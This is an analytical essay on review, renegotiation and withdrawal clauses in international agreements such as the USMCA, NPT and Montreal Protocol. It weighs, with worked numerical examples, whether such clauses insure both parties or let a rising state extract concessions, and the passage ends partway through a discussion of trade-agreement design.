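# Review and renegotiation clauses in international agreements, and who gains bargaining power from them

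## How treaties provide for their own review

Many international agreements include rules for revisiting their terms. A review clause requires the parties to meet at a set time to assess how the treaty is working, and may or may not give them power to change it. A renegotiation clause requires or allows them to bargain over the terms again, at a set time or after a specified event. Governments have written such clauses into treaties on nuclear weapons, trade, investment and the environment, and scholars disagree about who gains bargaining power from them.

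The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) came up for its first review on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico agreed to extend it for another sixteen years, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *USMCA review reviewed*. The United States declined to renew it "in its current form" and said it would keep pressing both countries about the agreement's "shortcomings", in a statement reprinted in the IELP Blog's *Trump Administration Decides Not To Extend USMCA for Another Term* (2026).

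### What a refusal is worth

How much a party can get by refusing to renew depends on the default outcome, its outside option and its exit costs. An ordinary lease involves all three. Suppose a baker's five-year lease on a shop is about to run out. The default outcome is what legally happens if she and the landlord agree on nothing. The lease may end, or it may continue at the old rent. Her outside option is what she would get by leaving, such as a similar shop two streets away at the same rent. Her exit costs are everything she would lose by leaving, such as the ovens she cannot move and the customers who will not follow her.

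Suppose the baker would lose 12,000 euros by moving. If the lease expires at the end of its term, the landlord can ask for almost 12,000 euros more over the new term, and she would still do better to pay than to move. If the lease continues at the old rent until both sign a new one, she can ignore the demand, unless the landlord can also end the lease on notice. The landlord's outside option is to find another tenant, but he loses money while the shop is empty.

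A state that leaves a treaty may still be bound by some of its obligations, and other governments may become warier of signing agreements with it. It may also suffer material losses, for example if it has built factories to serve a partner's market.

### The law when a treaty is silent

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules (official British text, FCDO 1980). Article 26 requires the parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith. The Convention's rules on changing a treaty rest almost entirely on consent.

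Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. For a treaty with many members, Article 40 requires that every contracting state be notified of a proposed amendment and allowed to take part in negotiating it. A party that dislikes the result can stay out. The old text then continues to govern its relations with the states that accepted the new one, so two versions of the treaty can be in force at once. Article 41 lets a smaller group change the terms among themselves, provided that the treaty does not forbid it and that they leave the other parties' rights and the treaty's overall purpose intact. These rules give little help to a state that wants better terms from a reluctant partner, since the partner can refuse indefinitely.

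Leaving a treaty is also hard. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits termination or withdrawal as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty with no exit provision may not withdraw unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. It must then give at least twelve months' notice.

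Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on fundamental change of circumstances, is a narrow remedy for outdated treaties. Its drafters worded it in the negative, and a state may rely on such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot use the article against a treaty that fixes a boundary, or where its own breach caused the change.

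Courts have read these conditions strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea to abandon a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary pointed to the end of communism, the project's shrinking economic value and new environmental knowledge. The judges found that none of this radically transformed the two sides' remaining obligations, and noted that the parties could have taken new knowledge into account under the treaty's existing articles. States can use Article 62 only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005) likewise writes in *Exiting Treaties* that claims of changed circumstances are "narrowly construed", so most unilateral departures count as breaches.

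The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, the state must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months. If one of them objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they have not reached one within twelve months, either side can request a conciliation commission, which has another twelve months to issue a nonbinding report.

A state that succeeds under Article 62 can only terminate, withdraw from or suspend the treaty, not obtain better terms. The article also does not cover changes the parties foresaw, such as a rival's steady growth or the progress of a technology. Negotiators most often worry about these changes when they sign, and a review clause lets them address them on a known date without having to prove anything about the past. However, as the Danube case hints, a government that has agreed to a procedure for handling change will find it harder to argue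 later that a change was unforeseen.

### What the clauses empower the parties to do

Some clauses set up a conference that can only assess the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons, commits them to pursue disarmament talks, and obliges the other members to renounce such weapons. Article VIII(3), in the text published online by the UN disarmament office (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*), calls for a conference "to review the operation of this Treaty". Delegates can discuss how the treaty is working, criticise one another and adopt a declaration, but they cannot alter an obligation. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly separates review from amendment. In the text published by its implementing body, the OPCW, the member states meet in "special sessions" to carry out reviews and "in the form of an Amendment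 Conference" to consider changes.

The NPT is hard to amend formally, and any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment. Any party may propose one, but one-third of the parties must request a conference to consider it. The amendment then needs "a majority of the votes of all the Parties", including the votes of every nuclear-weapon state and every party then sitting on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same combination of states must ratify it before it takes effect, and even then it binds only the states that ratify it.

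Technical limits go out of date too quickly for a process like that. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has an adjustment procedure for them: a way to change a treaty's technical limits for all parties without a formal amendment that each must ratify. The consolidated text, UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2000), sets out the steps:

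1. Panels of experts report, and at least every four years the parties assess the controls in the light of the evidence.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. Delegates try for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries with special terms under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties.
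4. The decision "shall be binding on all Parties" and normally takes effect six months after the formal notification.

A government that voted against a tighter limit must comply with it or leave the treaty. But the procedure applies only to chemicals the treaty already controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

A treaty with a fixed term ends after a set period unless the parties renew it. New START (the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic nuclear arms) "shall remain in force for 10 years", with an extension of no more than five. The two governments used the full extension in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The USMCA combines a fixed term with earlier reviews. Under the text from the US International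 Trade Administration (2023), it "shall terminate 16 years after the date of its entry into force" unless every party confirms that it wants to continue, and the first chance to confirm comes after six years. The NPT also began with a fixed term, and its Article X(2) required the parties to decide by majority after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. Ending the treaty was not an option, and in 1995 the parties made it permanent.

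A duty to renegotiate goes further than a duty to meet, because the parties must reach a decision. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply with its early controls, and Article 5(8) required the parties to review those countries' situation by 1995 and "adopt such revisions that may be deemed necessary". Under a stricter companion paragraph, the parties had to "decide by 1 January 1996" what controls developing countries would face on three further groups of chemicals. They had to use the adjustment procedure, which allowed a qualified majority to decide over a minority's objection. The parties did reach a decision, and by 2000 the text required developing countries to freeze their use of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, from 2016 and to end it by 2040.

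Other duties of this kind require much less. If World Trade Organization members amend a rule that the USMCA incorporates, the USMCA parties must "consult on whether to amend this Agreement", in the version from Global Affairs Canada, but they do not have to agree on an amendment.

Some treaties let a party withdraw by giving notice, without the other parties' consent. USMCA Article 34.6 provides that "A Party may withdraw from this Agreement by providing written notice". The withdrawal takes effect six months later, and the party does not have to give a reason. Arms control treaties usually set further conditions. A supreme-interests clause lets a state withdraw, after notice, if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article X(1) of the NPT, which contains that wording, also requires the state to explain the events to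 the other parties and to the UN Security Council. The condition is easier to meet than it appears, because the state itself "decides" whether such events have occurred.

Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports that 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. (Most of the sample was bilateral, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in multilateral treaties.) The usual notice period was twelve or six months, and few clauses required a state to give a reason for leaving. Some treaties allow withdrawal only at fixed intervals, which in effect makes each opening a review date. Many bilateral investment treaties continue to protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. Investment lawyers call this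 provision a sunset clause, though elsewhere that label usually means a fixed term.

### Eight treaties compared

The table gives the terms in the treaties themselves, leaving aside later custom. "With reasons" marks a supreme-interests clause.

| Treaty | Scheduled review | Decision rule | Default outcome | Notice to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | One conference, after eight years | No voting rule, so all must agree | Continues after 1936 until one party gives notice, which ends it for all | Two years |
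| NPT (1968) | One conference after five years; others at five-year intervals if a majority asks | Amendment: majority including all nuclear-weapon states and the atomic agency's board members | Continues indefinitely (since 1995) | Three months, with reasons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | One conference after five years, or sooner if a majority asks | Amendment: binds those that accept it, once a majority has | Continues indefinitely | Three months, with reasons |
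| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Every five years | Both parties | Continues indefinitely | Six months, with reasons |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | At least every four years | Adjustment: consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups | Existing limits continue | One year, after an initial four years |
| New START (2010) | None; the parties consider extension if either raises it | Both parties | Expires after ten years, or up to fifteen with an extension | Three months, with reasons |
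| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | Every five years from 2023 | Amendment: consensus, or three-quarters as a last resort | Continues indefinitely | One year, after an initial three years |
| USMCA (in force 2020) | After six years, then yearly if any party declines to extend | All three heads of government, in writing | Continues to year sixteen, then expires | Six months |

Several of these entries differ from official summaries. The United Nations press kit *The Eighth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2010) states that Article VIII(3) of the NPT provides for a review every five years, but the article requires only one conference and lets a majority of the parties ask for more. The summary in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* makes the same error about Article XII of that treaty, which requires one conference and does not mention later ones. Both summaries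 describe practice accurately enough. By 2006 the parties to the biological weapons treaty were holding the sixth of their five-yearly meetings, according to the BWPP, a group that followed the talks.

Whether a treaty requires regular reviews or its parties hold them only by habit affects bargaining. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required a review every five years, so either side had the right to insist on one, whereas a dissatisfied NPT member needs the support of a majority. Long practice does carry some legal weight, because under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention interpreters must take account of it where it shows that the parties agree on what a treaty means, but it is a weaker basis for demanding a review than an express duty.

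The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six months given in Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which surveys older treaties as models for an agreement on AI. Three months is short, since Finke calculates that even four months would fall at only the 28th percentile among 86 agreements. The remaining states have only those three months to change the departing government's mind or prepare for its absence.

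## The case that scheduled review makes agreements possible and durable

Governments sign treaties before they know who will gain most from them. Prices and technologies change, and terms that looked fair at first can leave one party with most of the benefit. A state that fears getting the smaller share may refuse to sign, or may sign and later break the treaty. A scheduled renegotiation insures it against this risk, because both sides commit for a limited time and then divide the gains again.

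The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has done the most to develop this view. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), she argues that, under common conditions, a fixed term is "what makes the commitment credible". One of her examples is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee and relied on importing countries to enforce them. The quotas also determined each exporter's voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their dominance, while many African growers, whose production was rising fast, wanted quotas that could change. A limited term with renegotiation at the end allowed both groups to sign. The agreements of 1968, 1976 and 1983 changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the first agreement to 30.8 per cent in the last.

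### How the model works

Koremenos first set out the argument formally in 2001. According to 2011 reading notes on her *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the model assumes two states that care about the future, dislike risk and share the same beliefs about what they do not yet know. It also assumes that writing a treaty to cover every contingency is impractical, and that negotiating or breaking a promise lowers a state's payoff. In the simplest version, with two periods, the states can sign nothing, sign one agreement for both periods, or sign for one period and renegotiate before the next.

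A simplified example with invented numbers shows how they choose. Suppose two coffee-growing countries can gain $100 million from a quota agreement in each of two five-year periods, and they agree to split it equally. Each gets $50 million in the first period, but in the second a shock shifts the split to $80 million for one and $20 million for the other. At the signing, each country has an even chance of getting either share. Because both dislike risk, each values this gamble at $32 million, below its average of $50 million.

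A permanent deal is therefore worth 50 plus 32, or 82, to each country. A fixed-term deal lets them restore the equal split after the shock. If renegotiating reduces each country's payoff by 5, the fixed-term deal is worth 50 plus 45, or 95, to each. If each could earn 42 per period without a treaty, or 84 in total, both would refuse the permanent deal and sign the fixed-term one.

If they had signed the permanent deal anyway, it might not have lasted. The country left with 20 could earn 42 on its own, so it would break the treaty unless it would lose more than 22 by doing so. The fixed term removes that temptation. It also gives the luckier country a reason to share its windfall, because after the treaty expires, it too would get only 42 without a new one.

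The best choice depends on the size of the shock and the cost of renegotiating. If the shock only moved the split to 60 and 40, each country might value the gamble at 48, and the permanent deal, now worth 98 to each, would be the best of the three options. If the shock were large but renegotiating cost each side 20, the fixed-term deal would be worth only 80 to each, and they would sign nothing.

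A country's loss from uncertainty is approximately rσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of its future share and r measures its dislike of risk. A fixed term is worth having when this loss exceeds k, the cost of renegotiating. Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) makes three predictions that follow the same logic: states should use fixed terms more often when uncertainty is greater, more often when they are more averse to risk, and less often when fixed terms are costly.

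### Insurance and learning

Koremenos gives two reasons why the division of gains may be uncertain, and each is best handled by a different kind of treaty. One is outside shocks, such as a crop failure or a new competitor. Because these can recur, states do best with a series of short agreements. Koremenos describes four food-aid agreements that the United States and Taiwan signed between 1957 and 1967. The first covered cotton, dairy products, tobacco and tallow. Some of the later ones dropped tobacco and tallow, and the total value rose, fell and rose again with supply and demand. In *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (2002), she extends the argument to unpredictable shocks to bargaining power itself, again using coffee as her example.

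The other reason is that nobody knows how a treaty will work until states have tried it, even if outside conditions do not change. Economists call a product whose value is learned only through use an experience good. In this case one renegotiation may be enough. The parties run the agreement for a trial period, correct the division of gains based on what they have learned, and then make it permanent. Learning is harder when results also depend on other things. If a drought follows the signing of a grain agreement, the parties cannot easily tell whether the drought or the agreement moved the price. The term for this in the notes on the 2001 model is noise, and the more of it there is, the less the parties gain by scheduling a renegotiation.

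Koremenos's main example of states learning from experience is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. When states negotiated it in the 1960s, they did not know who would join or how it would affect their security and civil nuclear industries. Some feared that it would obstruct European integration. The review conferences let states compare their fears with experience, and the fear about European integration proved groundless.

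The 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent only partly fits this account. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, a history of the extension, the United States had wanted a permanent treaty from the start. By 1995 its European allies had dropped their opposition, as the learning argument predicts. But the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, still opposed making the treaty permanent, although its members had lived under it for the same 25 years. In the model, the parties begin with the same beliefs and revise them in the same way, which leaves little room for such a disagreement.

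Learning can also end an agreement. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model a deal that favours one side, though neither side initially knows which. Either can leave at any time, and each does so once it is sufficiently convinced that the deal favours the other. Vaguer terms make the agreement last longer because they slow this learning. The parties in this model cannot renegotiate to compensate the less favoured side. Koremenos's parties can split the gains again, so bad news need not end their agreement. The comparison suggests that a review without any power to change the terms could do harm, because a state could learn from it that it is losing and get nothing in return.

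### What the treaty data show

To test the predictions, Koremenos drew a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's register of international agreements. The version described in her 2009 working paper, *The Continent of International Law*, contains 145 agreements, about half of them economic and the rest split almost evenly among the environment, human rights and security. At least two people independently recorded the clauses of each treaty. A separate group judged which problems the states had been trying to solve, so that nobody could infer uncertainty from the presence of a fixed term. The economic treaties came from the headings for investment, finance, monetary matters and agricultural commodities. None of these headings is for general trade agreements such as the USMCA.

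In Koremenos's 2016 book of the same title, which uses a larger sample, the typical agreement has a limited duration. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements do, but only just over half of the environmental ones. This matches the working paper, whose coders found significant uncertainty about future conditions in 80 per cent of economic agreements and 48 per cent of environmental ones. Economic and environmental treaties differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But Koremenos also tested the three predictions statistically across all four issue areas, and reports that they "strongly survive".

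The test is stronger evidence that uncertainty goes with fixed terms than it is for either explanation of why. Koremenos explains that coders could rate uncertainty as high if shocks might substantially shift the gains or if nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice. The measure therefore combines the conditions for insurance with those for learning, so a correlation with it cannot show which led negotiators to choose a fixed term.

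Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam pointed out a more basic difficulty in *Design in Context* (2014), which is that most research on treaty design had treated each agreement as a fresh start. They reanalysed the data to account for whether the same states already had agreements with one another, and found that these earlier agreements explain much of how states design new ones. The problem is hard to avoid in Koremenos's data because she counts an extended treaty once but a renegotiated treaty as a new agreement, so one long relationship can supply several entries.

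How much this finding weakens Koremenos's argument depends on why earlier agreements matter. If they matter because states that have worked together know better what to expect, the finding is close to her own argument about learning. If officials copy the clauses of the last treaty, a fixed term is weak evidence of the uncertainty they faced when they signed. The reanalysis does not show which explanation is right. It does not undermine the coffee case, where a record of the dispute over quotas shows why exporters wanted a limited term, but it makes the statistical pattern weaker evidence that negotiators tailor each treaty's duration to its circumstances.

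Evidence also suggests that fixed terms make agreements quicker to reach. The political scientist James Fearon argued that states bargain harder when they expect a deal to last, because they will have to live with its terms for longer. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this on a random sample of agreements and found that those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Some of that gap may arise because easy subjects lend themselves to both quick talks and short treaties. The study also describes a trade-off in which negotiators who want a quick result may have to accept a less durable agreement.

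Koremenos would object to that way of measuring durability. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that formal US treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements, which a president can conclude without a two-thirds vote of the Senate, and he took this as a sign of stronger commitment. Koremenos replies that the parties often intended the shorter agreements to end, and that what matters is whether the cooperation continues. By that standard, the four deals with Taiwan form a single durable relationship, even if each one was brief.

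This is a fair correction, but she also counts the end of the coffee agreements as a success, comparing it to ending treatment once a broken limb has healed. Prices had risen and steadied, Latin American economies had diversified, and the United States had won the Cold War. Winning the Cold War removed Washington's reason for supporting a cartel, but that isn't the same as solving the growers' problems. If a series of agreements counts as durable when it continues and as successful when it stops, almost no outcome could count against the claim. A stricter test would be whether the parties renewed when they still had something to gain from cooperating.

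### Other ways to make a treaty flexible

Besides renegotiation, states can protect themselves against unlucky turns with escape clauses, which let them temporarily suspend a concession without breaking or leaving the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) make the case for these clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. In their model, governments cannot foresee how strongly domestic firms will press for protection from imports. When the pressure becomes too great, a government raises its barriers and accepts a penalty, such as compensating the exporters it has hurt, then returns to the agreed terms in the next period. Its partners do not retaliate, partly because they may want to use the clause themselves.

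If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether. Because the two sides settle the penalty in advance, a shock does not reopen the rest of the bargain. This is why Rosendorff and Milner think fixed terms and planned renegotiations are "even more costly and hence less used".

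The claim about use does not hold for treaties in general. Almost all trade agreements have some form of escape clause, but the average agreement in Koremenos's book has none, while a fixed term is typical. The claim about cost is more plausible, at least for temporary shocks. A government facing one bad year needs a pause and has no reason to reopen the whole treaty. But an escape clause would not have done much for an African coffee exporter whose output had permanently doubled, because it needed a larger quota and therefore a new bargain.

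A right to withdraw can also persuade cautious governments to join. Helfer, who reports data on withdrawal clauses from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), compares such a clause to an insurance policy. He writes that, other things being equal, more states will ratify a treaty they can leave, and they can agree to deeper commitments in it. Environmental treaties have a particular problem, because a state can benefit from other countries' restraint without joining. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement participation* (Peacock and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work, including Koremenos and Nau's, suggesting that withdrawal clauses may ease this problem, especially if they have long notice periods.

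But when exit is easy, Helfer points out, states that fear their partners will leave have less reason to spend money on complying. Some governments want to be bound for this reason. Koremenos's coders found three problems behind a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius. Each government could gain by breaking its promises to the other. Mauritius depended on a single crop, sugar, and its future was uncertain, which in her model favours a short term. It also wanted to bind future governments so that foreigners would invest, which favours a long one. Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, likewise argue that exit clauses in investment treaties depend on both domestic uncertainty and the need for commitment. Negotiators therefore cannot decide how long a treaty should last from uncertainty alone.

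### What the argument assumes

Renegotiation works as insurance when neither country knows which of them will need it. In the numerical example, each country had the same chance of ending up with 80 as with 20, so both wanted the renegotiation. Rosendorff and Milner similarly simplify by studying two identical countries. If one country already expects to be the winner, the fixed term benefits only the other, and the expected winner will want compensation for accepting it or will hold out for a permanent agreement.

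The coffee agreement comes uncomfortably close to this. In 1962 both Brazil and the African growers could see that African production was rising, which is why the African growers wanted flexible quotas and Brazil did not. The growers resemble what Timothy Meyer, in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, calls an ascendant state, one that expects to grow more powerful during the life of the agreement. Koremenos's explanation can still hold if nobody knew how far or how fast production would grow, but the limited term also postponed a transfer that both sides expected.

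The 2001 model also assumes that renegotiation reflects new information and not a change in bargaining power. In the example, the luckier country accepted an equal split because it would still have earned only 42 without a treaty. If the same shock had raised its earnings outside the treaty to 70, it would have refused to go back to 50.

Finally, the review must be one that neither side can manipulate. Some changes, such as a frost, are outside any government's control, but governments can influence much of what negotiators will consider at the review. If coffee-exporting countries expect new quotas to be based on production, each has a reason to plant more trees before the talks. The new quotas would then favor countries that had expanded production over those that had held back to keep the price up.

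## The case that review lets the stronger party extract concessions

If power shifts between the signing of a treaty and its review, renegotiation may let the state that has gained power extract more concessions. Suppose two states, A and B, agree to limit a weapon, and B dismantles a factory to comply. By the review date, A has grown richer and B cannot easily rebuild. A can now demand better terms, even if neither side has learned anything new about how the treaty works.

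### How expiry changes the split

Suppose cooperation is worth 100 per term to two states, A and B, together. At signing, each would get 20 without a deal, so a deal creates a surplus of 60. They split the surplus equally, so each ends up with 50. By the time of the review, A would get 45 without a deal and B would get 10.

If the treaty expires after one term, the two states must bargain again from their new no-deal payoffs, which are 45 for A and 10 for B. That leaves a surplus of 45. Each state takes half of it, so A gets 67.5 and B gets 32.5. If the treaty continues by default, A already has 50 and would get only 45 by leaving. A therefore cannot credibly threaten to leave, and the split stays as it was.

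If A's no-deal payoff rises to 60, the surplus under expiry shrinks to 30 and A gets 75. Under continuation, A can credibly threaten to leave because 60 is more than 50, but B only has to offer it 60 to make it stay. Continuation therefore saves B 15, but it no longer protects B fully.

The two defaults produce different results because they determine what each state receives during renegotiation. After a treaty expires, both receive only their no-deal payoffs until they reach a new agreement, and B suffers more from the wait. While a treaty continues, both still receive 50, so A's outside option matters only if it is better than staying in the treaty. If a and b are the no-deal payoffs of A and B, A's share under expiry is 50 + (a − b)/2. Under continuation, it is 50 or a, whichever is larger, as long as a deal still benefits both.

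This arithmetic assumes that the two states bargain equally well and can transfer gains to each other without loss. It also assumes that a state that leaves goes without a treaty for the whole term. If A could withdraw and sign a new treaty the next day, it could get the same 67.5 through withdrawal as through expiry. A continuing treaty protects B only if leaving it is slow, damaging or hard to undo.

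### Why a rising state wants an easy way out

In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, Timothy Meyer argues that a rising state bears an opportunity cost when it accepts high exit costs. These costs keep the rules stable, but they also keep the original division of benefits in place after the state has become strong enough to get a better one. Meyer therefore expects such a state to ask for either a larger share of the benefits or lower exit costs before it joins. Negotiators can lower exit costs with a withdrawal clause, a fixed term, or provisions that affect whether the agreement is legally binding.

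In the example, A would collect 117.5 under a treaty that expires after the first term (50, then 67.5) and 100 under a continuing treaty with an even split. A therefore gives up 17.5 by accepting continuation on those terms.

The losses from withdrawing matter most when A's outside option is good. Suppose again that A could get 60 without a deal, but that withdrawing would reduce this by 15 through lost trust and legal trouble. Leaving is worth only 45, so A's threat to leave is empty again. If the treaty expires, A breaks no promise and gives no notice, so it avoids those losses and can bargain with an outside option worth the full 60.

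In Koremenos's insurance argument, both states want a fixed term, but in Meyer's account, one state demands it as a condition of signing. The treaty text looks the same in either case, so counting fixed terms cannot show which account is right. Evidence of what each government expected when it signed would be more useful.

Meyer argues that his analysis helps explain several patterns that had puzzled legal scholars. One is that weak agreements often develop into more constraining ones. We would expect this if a rising state avoids firm commitments until it has gained power, and then wants to lock in the terms that its new position allows. But it could also happen because governments learn that weak agreements work. Another pattern is that states with poor compliance records sometimes join agreements at least as often as states with good records. They might join because exit is easy, or because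 they plan to ignore the rules.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

A could try to reassure B by promising to keep the even split at the review. But once A has become stronger, it will have a reason to break the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they have studied it mostly as a cause of war.

The argument starts with why wars recur despite their costs, a puzzle that Fearon (1995) made central to the subject in *Rationalist explanations for war*. Because fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, some peaceful division should leave both better off. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such a division always exists, even when the prize seems impossible to divide. States sometimes fight anyway because no authority can hold them to the agreement.

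Suppose two rivals, A and B, share a territory that yields 100 a year for eleven years. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield and give the winner the rest. This year each side has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 a year to each, and both would do better by splitting the yield evenly and getting 50. But from next year, A would have a 90 percent chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth 72 a year to A, and it would accept nothing less. Even if A gives B the whole yield this year, B can expect at most 100 now and 28 in each of the next ten years, or 380. B can expect 440 over the same eleven years if it attacks now.

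A smaller shift need not lead to war. If A's chance of winning rose only to 60 per cent, and the two sides always shared equally what they saved by keeping the peace, B would get 50 this year and 42 a year afterwards. The total would be 470, so B would not attack. This is why Powell stresses large, rapid shifts in power. The state that is stronger for now demands at least as much as it could win by force, and its rival cannot credibly promise to keep conceding that much later. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both would prefer a reliable guarantee to a war, but they know that any guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

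Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account does not explain how fighting solves the problem. A similar question arises for treaties, because refusing to sign does not stop a rival from growing. If A and B had no treaty in the first term, A's no-deal payoff would still rise to 45, while B's would stay at 20 because it would have kept its factory. At the next negotiation they would split the gains 62.5 to 37.5. B would collect 57.5 over the two terms, compared with 82.5 if it had signed at the start and faced A's demand at the review, so it does better to sign even though it expects the demand.

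The commitment problem is therefore a weaker threat to treaties than to peace. A state that fears preventive war may lose everything by waiting, but one that signs a fixed-term treaty at least collects its share until the treaty ends. In the example, A's rise changes how the two states divide the gains from cooperation but does not stop them from cooperating.

### Hold-up

Part of A's advantage at the review comes from the treaty itself. Of the extra 17.5 that A collects under expiry, 12.5 comes from its own growth, which would have given it leverage over B even without the treaty. The other 5 comes from B having lowered its no-deal payoff by keeping its side of the bargain. This is hold-up, in which A demands better terms after B has made a commitment that it cannot easily reverse. The baker's landlord does the same when he raises the rent because she cannot move her ovens.

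The same thing can happen when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Powell discusses a model from an unpublished 1996 paper by Fearon, in which a concession today makes the adversary stronger tomorrow and so leads to further demands. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. A government that gives up a fortified border has less to bargain with the next time. Powell shows that the mechanism is the same whether power shifts because of a concession or because of uneven economic growth.

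The cause matters for treaty design, however, because no clause can stop a rival's economy from growing, but negotiators can decide how much each side must give up before the review and how easily it could undo those concessions. If B mothballed its factory instead of dismantling it, its no-deal payoff might fall only to 18. A would then get 63.5 at the review instead of 67.5.

Commitments by both sides can cancel out. If dismantling something also lowered A's no-deal payoff by 10, the split would depend only on A's growth. B is most vulnerable under a treaty that requires it to act early and irreversibly while A's obligations come later or are easy to undo.

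### Can the weaker party charge for the risk in advance?

The main reply to this argument is that a government that expects to be weaker at the review can ask for compensation when it signs. In the example, B will lose 17.5 in the second term compared with an even split, so it asks for 67.5 in the first. If the two terms are equally valuable and B does not discount the future, it gets 67.5 and then 32.5, for a total of 100, the same as under a permanent even split. A also gets 100, which is more than the 82.5 it would collect if the two had no treaty until the second term.

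B might not get the full amount, though. Signing a treaty at the start, instead of waiting until the second term, adds 60 to what the two states collect together. Equally skilled bargainers who looked ahead would split that 60 equally, bringing B's total to 87.5. B will get 32.5 of that in the second term, so it would get 55 in the first. The extra 5 exactly compensates B for dismantling its factory. B gets nothing for A's growth, which would have weakened B's position even without a treaty.

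The same reasoning applies to Meyer's ascendant state. If the treaty continues by default, A will ask for 62.5 in the first term because it knows it will get only 50 in the second, for a total of 112.5, the same as under expiry. When both sides foresee the shift and can pay each other freely, the clause changes when each state gets its money but not the total. A review clause favours the stronger party only if something prevents this advance payment.

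One obstacle is that A may be unable to pay. Suppose the treaty comes up for renewal four times, and B loses 17.5 each time. To match a permanent even split, B would need an extra 70 at the start, for a total of 120, but the first term is worth only 100. A would have to promise the rest for later, and it cannot credibly make that promise. A state that expects to grow rich may also be poor when it signs, or its parliament may refuse to pay for an advantage the state does not yet have.

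B may also misjudge the shift. If it expects A's no-deal payoff to reach only 25, it will expect to lose 7.5 at the review and ask for 57.5 in the first term. It then gets 32.5 in the second, for a total of 90 instead of 100. A may know more about its own prospects and has a reason to play them down, which Powell describes as an informational problem. Under a continuing treaty with an even split, B would have lost nothing by its mistake, because A would still have had no reason to give up 50 for 45.

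Finally, B may protect itself by disarming less. Suppose it keeps its factory, so that its no-deal payoff stays at 20, but the treaty is then worth only 96 per term. The two states split the first term evenly, at 48 each. At the review, A gets 60.5 and B gets 35.5. Over the two terms, B collects 83.5, which is 1 more than if it had disarmed fully without compensation, and A collects 108.5, which is 9 less. The fear of hold-up reduces their combined payoff by 8, and because A is worse off, even the stronger party has a reason to accept limits on what it can demand later. In a trade agreement, a company might similarly decide not to build a factory for a market that could close at the next review.

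### Property rules and liability rules

Governments usually cannot compensate each other without waste, although the example so far has assumed that they can. In disputes under the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), governments had paid cash compensation only twice by 2011. More often, an injured country compensates itself by raising tariffs, which also hurts its own consumers.

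Giovanni Maggi and Robert Staiger's *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation* (2015) studies how governments should write a trade agreement when they can renegotiate it later but compensation is wasteful. It compares two kinds of contract. Under a property rule, one country owns a right, such as the right to export without facing new barriers, and the other can obtain it only with the owner's consent. Under a liability rule, the importing country may put up a barrier without consent if it pays damages that the contract fixed in advance.

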